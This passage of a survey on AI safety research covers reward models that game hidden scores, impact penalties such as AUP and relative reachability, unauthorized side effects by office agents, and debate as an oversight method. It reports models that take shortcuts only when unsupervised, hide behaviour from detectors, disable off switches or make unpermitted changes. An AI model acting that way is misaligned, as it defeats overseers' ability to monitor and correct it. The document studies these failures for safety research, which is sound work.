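Clearer evidence comes from Çağatan and Zhao, who trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights using reinforcement learning. With the absent supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones. A model that always took the shortcut would average less than 35 visible points, because the goal is worth 50 and the penalty would subtract 15 on average. So this model must have avoided the shortcut in some supervised episodes while still taking it in unsupervised ones. In the boat race, the two largest models went back and forth over one arrow and ended with about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones. These failures persisted despite finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for randomness.

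In practical training, the closest equivalent to a blocked camera is a model that influences its own grading, for instance by writing weak tests or telling users what they want to hear. Çağatan and Zhao note that developers have usually discovered such behavior only after training. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the usual remedy in early 2025 was patching: noticing the bad behavior and changing the reward so that it no longer favors that behavior. Developers also limit what agents can do and penalize drift from the starting model, although the size of the drift is a poor measure of the danger.

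Patching works only on detectable behavior, and adding the detector to the reward can make that behavior harder to detect. This happened with the blocks in REALab. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same to happen with capable language models, and recommend against ordinary long-horizon training on a monitor's output unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning.

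## Impact penalties, 2017 to 2026: discouraging side effects nobody listed

An agent can do damage without interfering with its reward. In the box environment of the 2017 gridworld suite, agents trapped the box in a corner because that was the shortest way to the goal and the box had no effect on the reward. They could have taken a slightly longer path and pushed the box to the right, where it would have stayed movable.

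The designer could subtract points for pushing the box into a corner, but a real workplace contains far more breakable things than anyone can list. An impact penalty replaces the list with a single term that grows with how much an action changes which states the agent can reach or which goals it can achieve. If it works, the designer only has to describe the task.

### Task utility minus a weighted penalty

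Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which appeared as a preprint in 2017, gave the idea its general form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility of the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. The proposal was for u to have an upper limit that the AI could approach fairly easily and for R to have no limit, so that no gain on the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

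R is hard to define because everything an AI does changes something, and small changes can grow. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, and Alice wins instead of Bob. The AI could not have predicted this, so serving the apricots should count as low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare how likely different outcomes are if somebody switches the AI on with how likely they are if nobody ever does. One version of R tracks millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, because an AI taking over the world could hardly avoid disturbing some of them.

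This was a sketch for an AI far more powerful than any that existed. To test the idea, researchers needed a penalty that a small agent could compute.

### The baseline and the measure of deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two choices. One is the baseline state, with which the penalty compares the actual state. The other is the measure of deviation, d, which determines how different the two states count as being. At each step the agent receives

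r − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

where r is the task reward and β is the weight. The weight should be high enough to stop an agent from walking through a vase to save a few steps, but low enough to let it break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

The obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in two gridworlds with conveyor belts. In the first, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. A penalty for departing from the starting state works well here, since the vase was intact at the start. In the second, the belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent's task is just to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with the same baseline takes the dish off the belt before the person can eat it, a behavior called interference. Agents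 with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone.

The inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would then have eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to step in. On the other belt, the vase would have broken, so after the agent rescues it, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step. An agent that rescues the vase and keeps it safe for the remaining 18 steps scores 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 4 steps, it scores 50 − 4 = 46. In the experiments, agents with this baseline collected the reward and then returned the vase to the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

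The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The person eats the sushi either way, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. Any penalty for rescuing the vase applies once, when the agent rescues it, and undoing the rescue doesn't cancel that penalty.

This baseline misses delayed effects if the penalty compares only current states. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, it is broken in the baseline too. The penalty therefore has to compare two predicted futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing instead of taking the action.

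For the deviation, one could measure how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But this measure treats all irreversible changes alike, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. It also fails on the box board, because pushing the box in any direction leaves the agent on the other side of it, so the exact earlier arrangement is out of reach either way. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed relative reachability:

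d = average over all states y of max(reach(baseline, y) − reach(actual, y), 0)

In the simplest version, reach(x, y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. All four are reachable when both vases are intact. If the agent breaks one vase, only two remain reachable, so d is 0.5. If it breaks both, only one remains and d is 0.75. Pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it aside, and agents with this penalty took the longer path.

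The measure depends on what the designer counts as a state. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so in a room with ten vases the penalty is 0.5 for breaking the first and about 0.001 for the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps learned from human feedback. They also say the exact measure is not practical beyond gridworlds. It compares every pair of states, and their agents used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if they did nothing.

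### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions in addition to the task reward. For each one, the agent learns Q(s,a), the most it could still earn on that reward after taking action a in state s. An action's penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

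Penalty(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

Multiplying an auxiliary reward by ten would multiply its share of the penalty by ten, so AUP divides by the total value of doing nothing:

Reward(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a) / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and doing nothing leaves their values at 8 and 5. Smashing a vase leaves them at 4 and 5. The changes add up to 4 + 0 = 4, and dividing by 8 + 5 = 13 gives a scaled penalty of about 0.31. If smashing the vase gains the agent 0.2 on its task and the penalty's weight λ is 1, the total is 0.2 − 0.31 = −0.11, so the agent leaves the vase alone. It would smash the vase if λ were below 0.65.

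The auxiliary rewards don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough on the box board. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others. An agent that stays able to achieve arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to achieve the one its designers intended. Relative reachability is the special case with one auxiliary reward for each state.

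AUP also penalizes increases. An action that raised the second value from 5 to 9 would receive the same 0.31 penalty as smashing the vase. Penalizing increases discourages an agent from disabling its off switch, which a penalty for decreases alone would not do. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch greatly raises its auxiliary values.

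Turner and colleagues tested these choices on five small boards. The table shows whether each agent behaved as intended.

| Agent | Keeps a crate movable | Avoids a pacing human | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't undo a rescue | Lets a pallet through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
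| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalty for decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full version plans ahead with a perfect model of the board, which changes the penalty for disabling the off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. With the tests' discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever has a value of 250. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on its next move, so doing nothing has a value of 249, and disabling the switch immediately seems to change almost nothing. A planner that simulates both options for several steps compares staying on with being off, so the penalty becomes very large.

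Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized increases. They claim that AUP has the advantage of needing only a value estimate for each auxiliary reward, which a neural network might learn. They prove that table-based Q-learning converges to the right AUP values, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

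### SafeLife

In the gridworlds, each board had one side effect to avoid and at most dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid where a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbors and a living cell survives only with two or three. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red cells. Green patterns are worth nothing, but many collapse if the agent disturbs them. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce new yellow cells at random. The software generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't pass by memorizing one board.

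The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. In a level with random events, more than one outcome is possible without the agent, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare average cell densities over 1,000 later time steps. Agents must not train on this score.

They trained agents with PPO, first without a penalty and then with a simple one that subtracted reward for every cell that differed from its starting value.

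| Task | Weight of the penalty | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 499 |
| Building, no spawners | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 773 |
| Building, no spawners | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 978 |
| Removing, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 131 |
| Removing, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 988 |
| Removing, with spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,001 |

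Both scores are fractions of the maximum possible for the level. Without a penalty, the agents learned their tasks but caused a lot of damage. The penalty reduced the damage mostly by making the agent do less. In levels with spawners, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised disturbance of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new cells to restore the starting state. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 lowered its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without making it safer.

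*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the software recorded what it saw. A small network learned to compress each view into a single number, and this number, whose meaning nobody had chosen, became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

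| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Removing | About equal | About 75% |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

AUP's result on the last task is the most impressive, because the simple starting-state penalty usually earned no reward there. On the removing task and the one with more green cells, the simple penalty prevented more damage than AUP but earned less reward. AUP took 8 GPU-hours per trial, compared with 6 for plain PPO.

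The method was also fragile. It did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, the opposite of the gridworld results, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made it stop moving. The main tests used the same eight levels for training and evaluation, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. AUP also does nothing to prevent damage while the agent is learning.

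So the measure survived a move from dozens of states to billions, and from tables to small neural networks.

### What a penalty would need in a language model

Impact penalties have not become a standard part of training language models. One obstacle is that it is unclear what "doing nothing" means for an agent with tools. On a grid, the agent can stand still with little effect. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A penalty that compares the agent's actions with this outcome would not count coffee spilled in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Wainwright and Eckersley worry that such a car might select letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive option.

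An agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database is in a similar position. Stopping would leave half the records in the wrong place. Finishing the job and ruining it would both change that state a lot, so the penalty may not distinguish them. The penalty also requires an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had stopped. A developer can copy a file system and test both cases, but can't do the same with a customer who is waiting for a reply.

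The auxiliary values are a harder problem. In SafeLife, learning the values for one auxiliary reward on a few similar levels took a million steps, and a language-model agent would need estimates that hold for almost any combination of documents and tools. Even accurate values might miss side effects, because they describe what the agent itself can still achieve. An assistant that sends a confidential file to the wrong customer can still do nearly everything it could do before, so its auxiliary values would barely change and the penalty would be close to zero. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the SafeLife paper that effects far from the agent may not show up in its auxiliary values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's form but replaces the values with other kinds of scores.

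Choosing the penalty's weight, λ, is another difficulty. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly 1. Since the goal was also worth 1, an agent with λ above 1 never finished. In SafeLife, problems began at a weight somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, but the two weights aren't comparable because the SafeLife version didn't divide the penalty by the total auxiliary value. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score for each penalty and board. This is reasonable for comparing penalties, but the hidden score isn't available in real training.

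One could instead start with a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent becomes useful. *Conservative Agency* suggests this, and a LessWrong post on the same work, *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, reports experimental support for raising the permitted impact step by step. The procedure is sensible for one task, but a general assistant might be asked to draft a letter and later to delete a thousand old accounts. A weight low enough to permit the deletion will also permit a great deal of accidental damage while the assistant drafts the letter.

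Unlike gridworld agents, language models are trained on text about vases and confidential files, so developers can tell them in words to leave other things alone. Developers can also restrict the models' tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes systems that give each tool call only the permissions it needs, and one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, though the label is only advisory. These systems still take reversibility into account, but through rules about particular tools instead of a penalty subtracted from reward.

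### Side effects in office work

These measures have not solved the problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 ordinary, non-malicious requests involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each request, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized, and a program checked every change the agent made against that list. In one task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to 11 o'clock, and the agent also sends new invitations to outside partners. In another, the agent replies to a customer about an outage, as requested, but also adds a comment to an internal ticket about the same outage.

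Agents made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in about half of those cases people outside the organization could see it. The rate was highest when the request was ambiguous, at 38.8%, compared with 8.4% on unambiguous tasks. For example, Alice had sent two emails with the same subject, and the user asked the agent to forward "the" email. The models had instructions to ask in such cases.

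Measuring only whether the agent finished the job would miss many unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the user's goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6% of runs), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Among all successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. The figure falls to 4.1% when ambiguous tasks are excluded, since these have no goal to fail and count as successes automatically.

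The test measures whether a change was permitted, not whether it was harmful. An extra comment on an internal ticket is easy to delete and may be helpful, and an impact penalty would barely penalize it. The researchers chose a strict standard so that a program could apply it. Three people who had not worked on the paper reviewed a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 of them and agreed with the program on 72 of those.

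An impact penalty was supposed to spare designers from listing what the agent must not do, but this standard requires researchers to list what it may do. That is feasible for 201 prepared tasks but not for everything a user might ask. The paper cites none of the work on relative reachability or AUP, so it is only weak evidence that even the concept came from the toy models.

The weight does have a close counterpart. On 115 of the tasks, the researchers told three of the models to get confirmation before acting. Unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but as in SafeLife, the added caution also reduced the share of runs that reached the goal, in this case by 13 to 17 percentage points.

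Users may also turn that caution off. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents kept notes from routine chores for use in later tasks. When an agent had noted a user's request to stop asking for confirmation during a chore, its rate of unsafe actions in later, much higher-stakes situations rose from below 1% to between 66% and 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to between 35% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.7. The agents also skipped optional safety checks that they could have run without bothering anyone. Reading the notes does not reliably catch this, because how broadly a note was worded did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely.

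## Debate over hidden digits, 2018: the first experiment

A person checking an agent's work for unauthorized changes has to recognize them, just as a labeler has to recognize the better of two answers. Some work is too long, or its flaws too subtle, for anyone to do this unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* having a second AI system point out the flaws.

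### The debate game

The game has four steps:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.

The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards the debaters for winning. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without running the debate.

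One of the paper's examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the reply that most hurts the other's case, so the debate follows a single line of argument and the judge doesn't have to consider every fact about both places. Similarly, a novice at Go can't evaluate an expert's move, but can watch two strong players finish the game and then count the score.

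The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the claim as one to test separately for each kind of question and judge.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, in which they replace the human with a program H. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, while the debaters have unlimited computing power. The questions that H can settle then depend on how many statements it receives. In the table, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "whatever the reply y".

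| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

P contains the questions the judge can answer alone, and NP contains the questions for which it can check a proposed solution. Irving and colleagues compare NP to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a person has to recognize a good result. PSPACE, which is thought to be far larger, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer.

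One example is counting the primes below a large number. Checking whether one number is prime is easy, but there may be far too many numbers to check. In a small case, Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are really 6. She also has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 7. Bob then points to a half where her count is wrong, and she has to divide that half in the same way:

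| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. She can't avoid this ruling by dividing the error differently, because a wrong total requires a wrong count in at least one half. There are about 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, but the same procedure needs only 100 halvings.

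Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. Their judge never makes a mistake, and their debaters can compute anything. An honest Alice would have to know the true count, and the best known algorithm for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take her roughly 2⁵⁰ steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* criticizes the original framework for similarly assuming that the honest side can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Halving also fails for simulations that involve chance, because Alice could choose each random event so that every step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely unlikely.

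### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 weren't good enough to test the idea in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed.

The judge is a small neural network. The researchers trained one judge in advance to name a digit from 6 nonzero (not black) pixels, chosen at random each time, and another to do the same from 4. Given random pixels from the test images, the 6-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the 4-pixel judge 48.2%.

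In the game, one debater argues for the true digit and the other for a wrong one, which it must name before play starts. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge has its 6 or 4 pixels. The judge network then scores all ten digits, and the debater whose claimed digit scores higher wins.

The debaters choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, not with neural networks. Before each move, the search simulates the rest of the game 10,000 times, concentrating on the more promising lines of play. Each simulation, or rollout, ends with the judge's verdict on a full set of pixels.

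For each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the image counted as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. The search is partly random, so a liar with nine attempts could win one by luck. To reduce this effect, the researchers averaged three runs of each game. Without the averaging, the honest player's overall win rate would have been about one percentage point lower.

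They also tried a version without commitment, in which the liar doesn't name a digit and wins if the judge scores any wrong digit highest.

| Pixels | Judge with random pixels | Who moves first | Honest wins, liar commits | Honest wins, no commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest player | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | | Liar | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | | *Average* | *88.9%* | *74.4%* |
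| 4 | 48.2% | Honest player | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | | Liar | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 4 | | *Average* | *85.2%* | *59.7%* |

When the debaters committed to their labels in advance, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when 6 pixels were shown, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when 4 were shown. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post about the paper, suggests that an image is more likely to contain convincing pixels for the truth than for a lie, so six pixels, half chosen by an honest debater and half by a malicious one, can be much better than six random ones.

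### Why commitment matters, and why 8 and 9 make good lies

Without commitment, the liar can switch to a different digit during the game. In a sample game from OpenAI's post, the image shows a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which both digits share. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and wins. If Alice hadn't committed to 6, she could have used her remaining pixels to suggest a digit with a stroke in that corner, such as a 3. Bob would then have to choose pixels that rule out all nine wrong digits instead of only the 6.

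Moving last also helps the liar more when it doesn't have to commit to an answer in advance. With 4 pixels and no commitment, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0% of the time, hardly better than the judge did with random pixels.

The judge's mistakes when shown random pixels followed no clear pattern, but the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could reveal only nonzero (white) pixels. An 8 is white in most of the places where a 5 is, so hardly any white pixel of a 5 counts against an 8. The best refutation would be a black pixel where an 8 should be white, but the rules didn't allow debaters to reveal one, so how hard a lie was to refute depended on the rules as well as the debaters' skill.

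### What the experiment took for granted

Several things that a real debate would have to achieve are built into this setup.

- Revealed pixels are always genuine. The liar can choose misleading ones but can't invent any, whereas in a conversation every statement might be false.
- The judge doesn't change. Training it together with the debaters would have required the right answers, which debate is supposed to supply. But a fixed network also can't learn that an opponent chose half of its evidence.
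- The search runs directly against the judge, on the test images themselves. No debater could try 10,000 continuations on a human judge before each statement.
- Nobody trained a debater. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether training would lead to honest play. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies, and then lose to one that starts lying again.
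- Knowing more stands in for reasoning better. The judge lacks pixels, while a person overseeing a very capable system might have all the evidence and still not understand it.

The researchers also assigned the honest and lying roles. They argue that if the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy and a well-trained debater would choose it. This holds for optimal players, but it again leaves open what training produces.

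*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from later in 2018, called the results promising but asked whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are hard to check. It also asked whether people could judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

### A stronger comparison than random pixels

Random pixels are a weak comparison, because nobody chose them to be informative. A better test of debate is whether the second debater adds anything to what one capable AI could do alone. In consultancy, a single AI argues to the judge unopposed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) distinguishes three versions:

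- In single consultancy, the AI argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time.
- Ensembled consultancy runs one consultancy for each answer and averages the judge's verdicts.
- Double consultancy shows the judge both sets of arguments together, but neither side gets to reply to the other.

Double consultancy is the closest to debate, so comparing the two shows how much refutation by itself helps. In the digit game, one AI would pick three pixels to support the 5 and another would pick three to support the 8, without seeing each other's choices.

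A LessWrong post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, reruns a version of the digit experiment with a different form of consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge 4. The agents search the game exactly, and the main score is how often the first agent's chosen answer is correct. The post also uses FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. These are the results with a judge trained only on random cells:

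| Images | Judge with 4 random cells | Average over all choices of 4 cells | Consultancy | Debate, four turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

Debate beats consultancy on all three. But the agent in the third column, which has no opponent and does no clever selection, does about as well as debate by naming the answer with the highest average score over all 58,905 ways to choose 4 cells. Most of the improvement over random pixels on MNIST therefore doesn't require a debate.

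Consultancy does worse than this average because a strong search finds rare sets of cells that fool the judge. Gao and colleagues measured the same over-optimization with reward networks. In debate, an opponent limits it by choosing half of the cells. Debate's advantage disappeared when the post's judges instead trained on the cells that the agents selected and could see the claimed answer. On MNIST, consultancy then scored 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%.

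These results don't rule out a benefit in other settings. As the post points out, random cells are quite informative about a digit, but random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. The post also suggests that arguments may help most when the judge is short of computing power, as in the complexity argument, rather than short of evidence, as in the digit game.

### When truth-telling wins

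Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, generalized the pixel game into a model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals N features. The judge updates correctly on each one but ignores the fact that the debaters selected them strategically. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

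If the answer depends on no more than N features, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. With just one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this happens, which a bridge with ten bolts can illustrate:

- *Unfair questions.* The bridge is safe only if all ten bolts are sound, and each debater can reveal five facts. The honest debater shows five sound bolts while the other talks about the paint. If the judge thinks each remaining bolt is as likely to be broken as sound, the probability that the bridge is safe is 1/32, or about 3%, even if it is perfectly safe.
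- *Unstable debates.* If the question is whether the number of sound bolts is even, the same judge stays at 50% until somebody reveals the last bolt.
- *Distracting evidence.* A liar points out that one bolt has the wrong serial number, and the honest debater has to spend a move on the certificate that explains it. Enough of these distractions use up the judge's patience.

Their model also implies that if the result changes a lot when the debaters swap turn order, it is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer. The MNIST results fit this pattern. The order of play changed the honest player's win rate by about 3 points with commitment and by 14 to 17 points without it.

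Debate works better in the model when each argument is independent evidence. The order of play then makes no difference, and both sides start with their strongest points. But a short debate can still mislead. Suppose the truth has six pieces of evidence that each add 1 to its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that it is right), and the lie has two that each subtract 2. From even odds, two arguments per side leave the truth at 2 − 4 = −2, a probability of about 12%. Allowing up to six per side brings it to 6 − 4 = 2, or about 88%.

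Feature debate doesn't let debaters make general claims that they then have to defend, though Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to debate's success. Alice's totals in the prime-counting game are claims of this kind. If debaters could only reveal whether single numbers are prime, they would need about 10³⁰ moves to establish how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. When Alice states totals that Bob can challenge, halving the range 100 times is enough.

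## Debate between language models, 2022 to 2026: what survived outside the toy

In the digit game, all the evidence was genuine and nobody had to train the debaters. Once language models could write passable arguments, researchers began to drop these assumptions. At first they still used a judge who lacked evidence that the debaters could see.

### Debates over a hidden story

Much of this work used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defends the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. In the design closest to the digit game, only the debaters can read the story, and the judge sees the lines they quote. Genuine quotations replace the pixels, but a debater can also make false claims about what the quotations show. In one debate about why a family is traveling through space, one debater quotes a woman's plans for a large community and many babies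 as proof that the family are missionaries, and the other quotes the grandfather's remark about a hundred million dollars as proof that they want money.

The earliest experiments, by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, used one-turn and two-turn debates between people and produced no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. They attributed the benefit to the length, flexibility and interactivity of their debates.

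Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from language models in 2024, again with the story hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy, and its lead grew as the debaters became more skilled, although the trend was unclear among the strongest ones. Part of that lead may have come from a weak comparison, because their judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A consultant argues for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, will score 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, the same as guessing.

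Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael addressed this problem in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They fine-tuned the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts so that it no longer favored whoever was speaking. Then they trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, to win debates against copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the software played out the rest of the debate from each. Training raised the probability of the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

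The trained debaters won 67% of their debates against other versions of the model, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more convincing, but it did not improve the judge's accuracy. The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. The consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

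Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with the three versions of consultancy:

| What the judge receives | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together, with no replies | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant remained when neither side could reply to the other. One-turn debates, which leave no room for replies, were also as accurate as two-turn debates. So in this experiment the judge gained mainly from seeing a case for each answer. There was little sign that refutation, the mechanism Irving and colleagues emphasized in 2018, helped the judge much.

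### When the judge can read everything

A debater who quotes the right passage helps a judge who can't read the story, but this may only show that the debater is good at finding evidence. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran debates on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, judged by a weaker model that could see the whole problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) points out that debate also didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly. These results pointed away from what the reruns of the digit game had suggested, which was that arguments might help most when a judge is short of computing power rather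 than evidence.

Elasky and colleagues tried to explain when debate helps. In their version, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic decides whether to agree. Neither has to defend an answer it considers wrong. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues alone.

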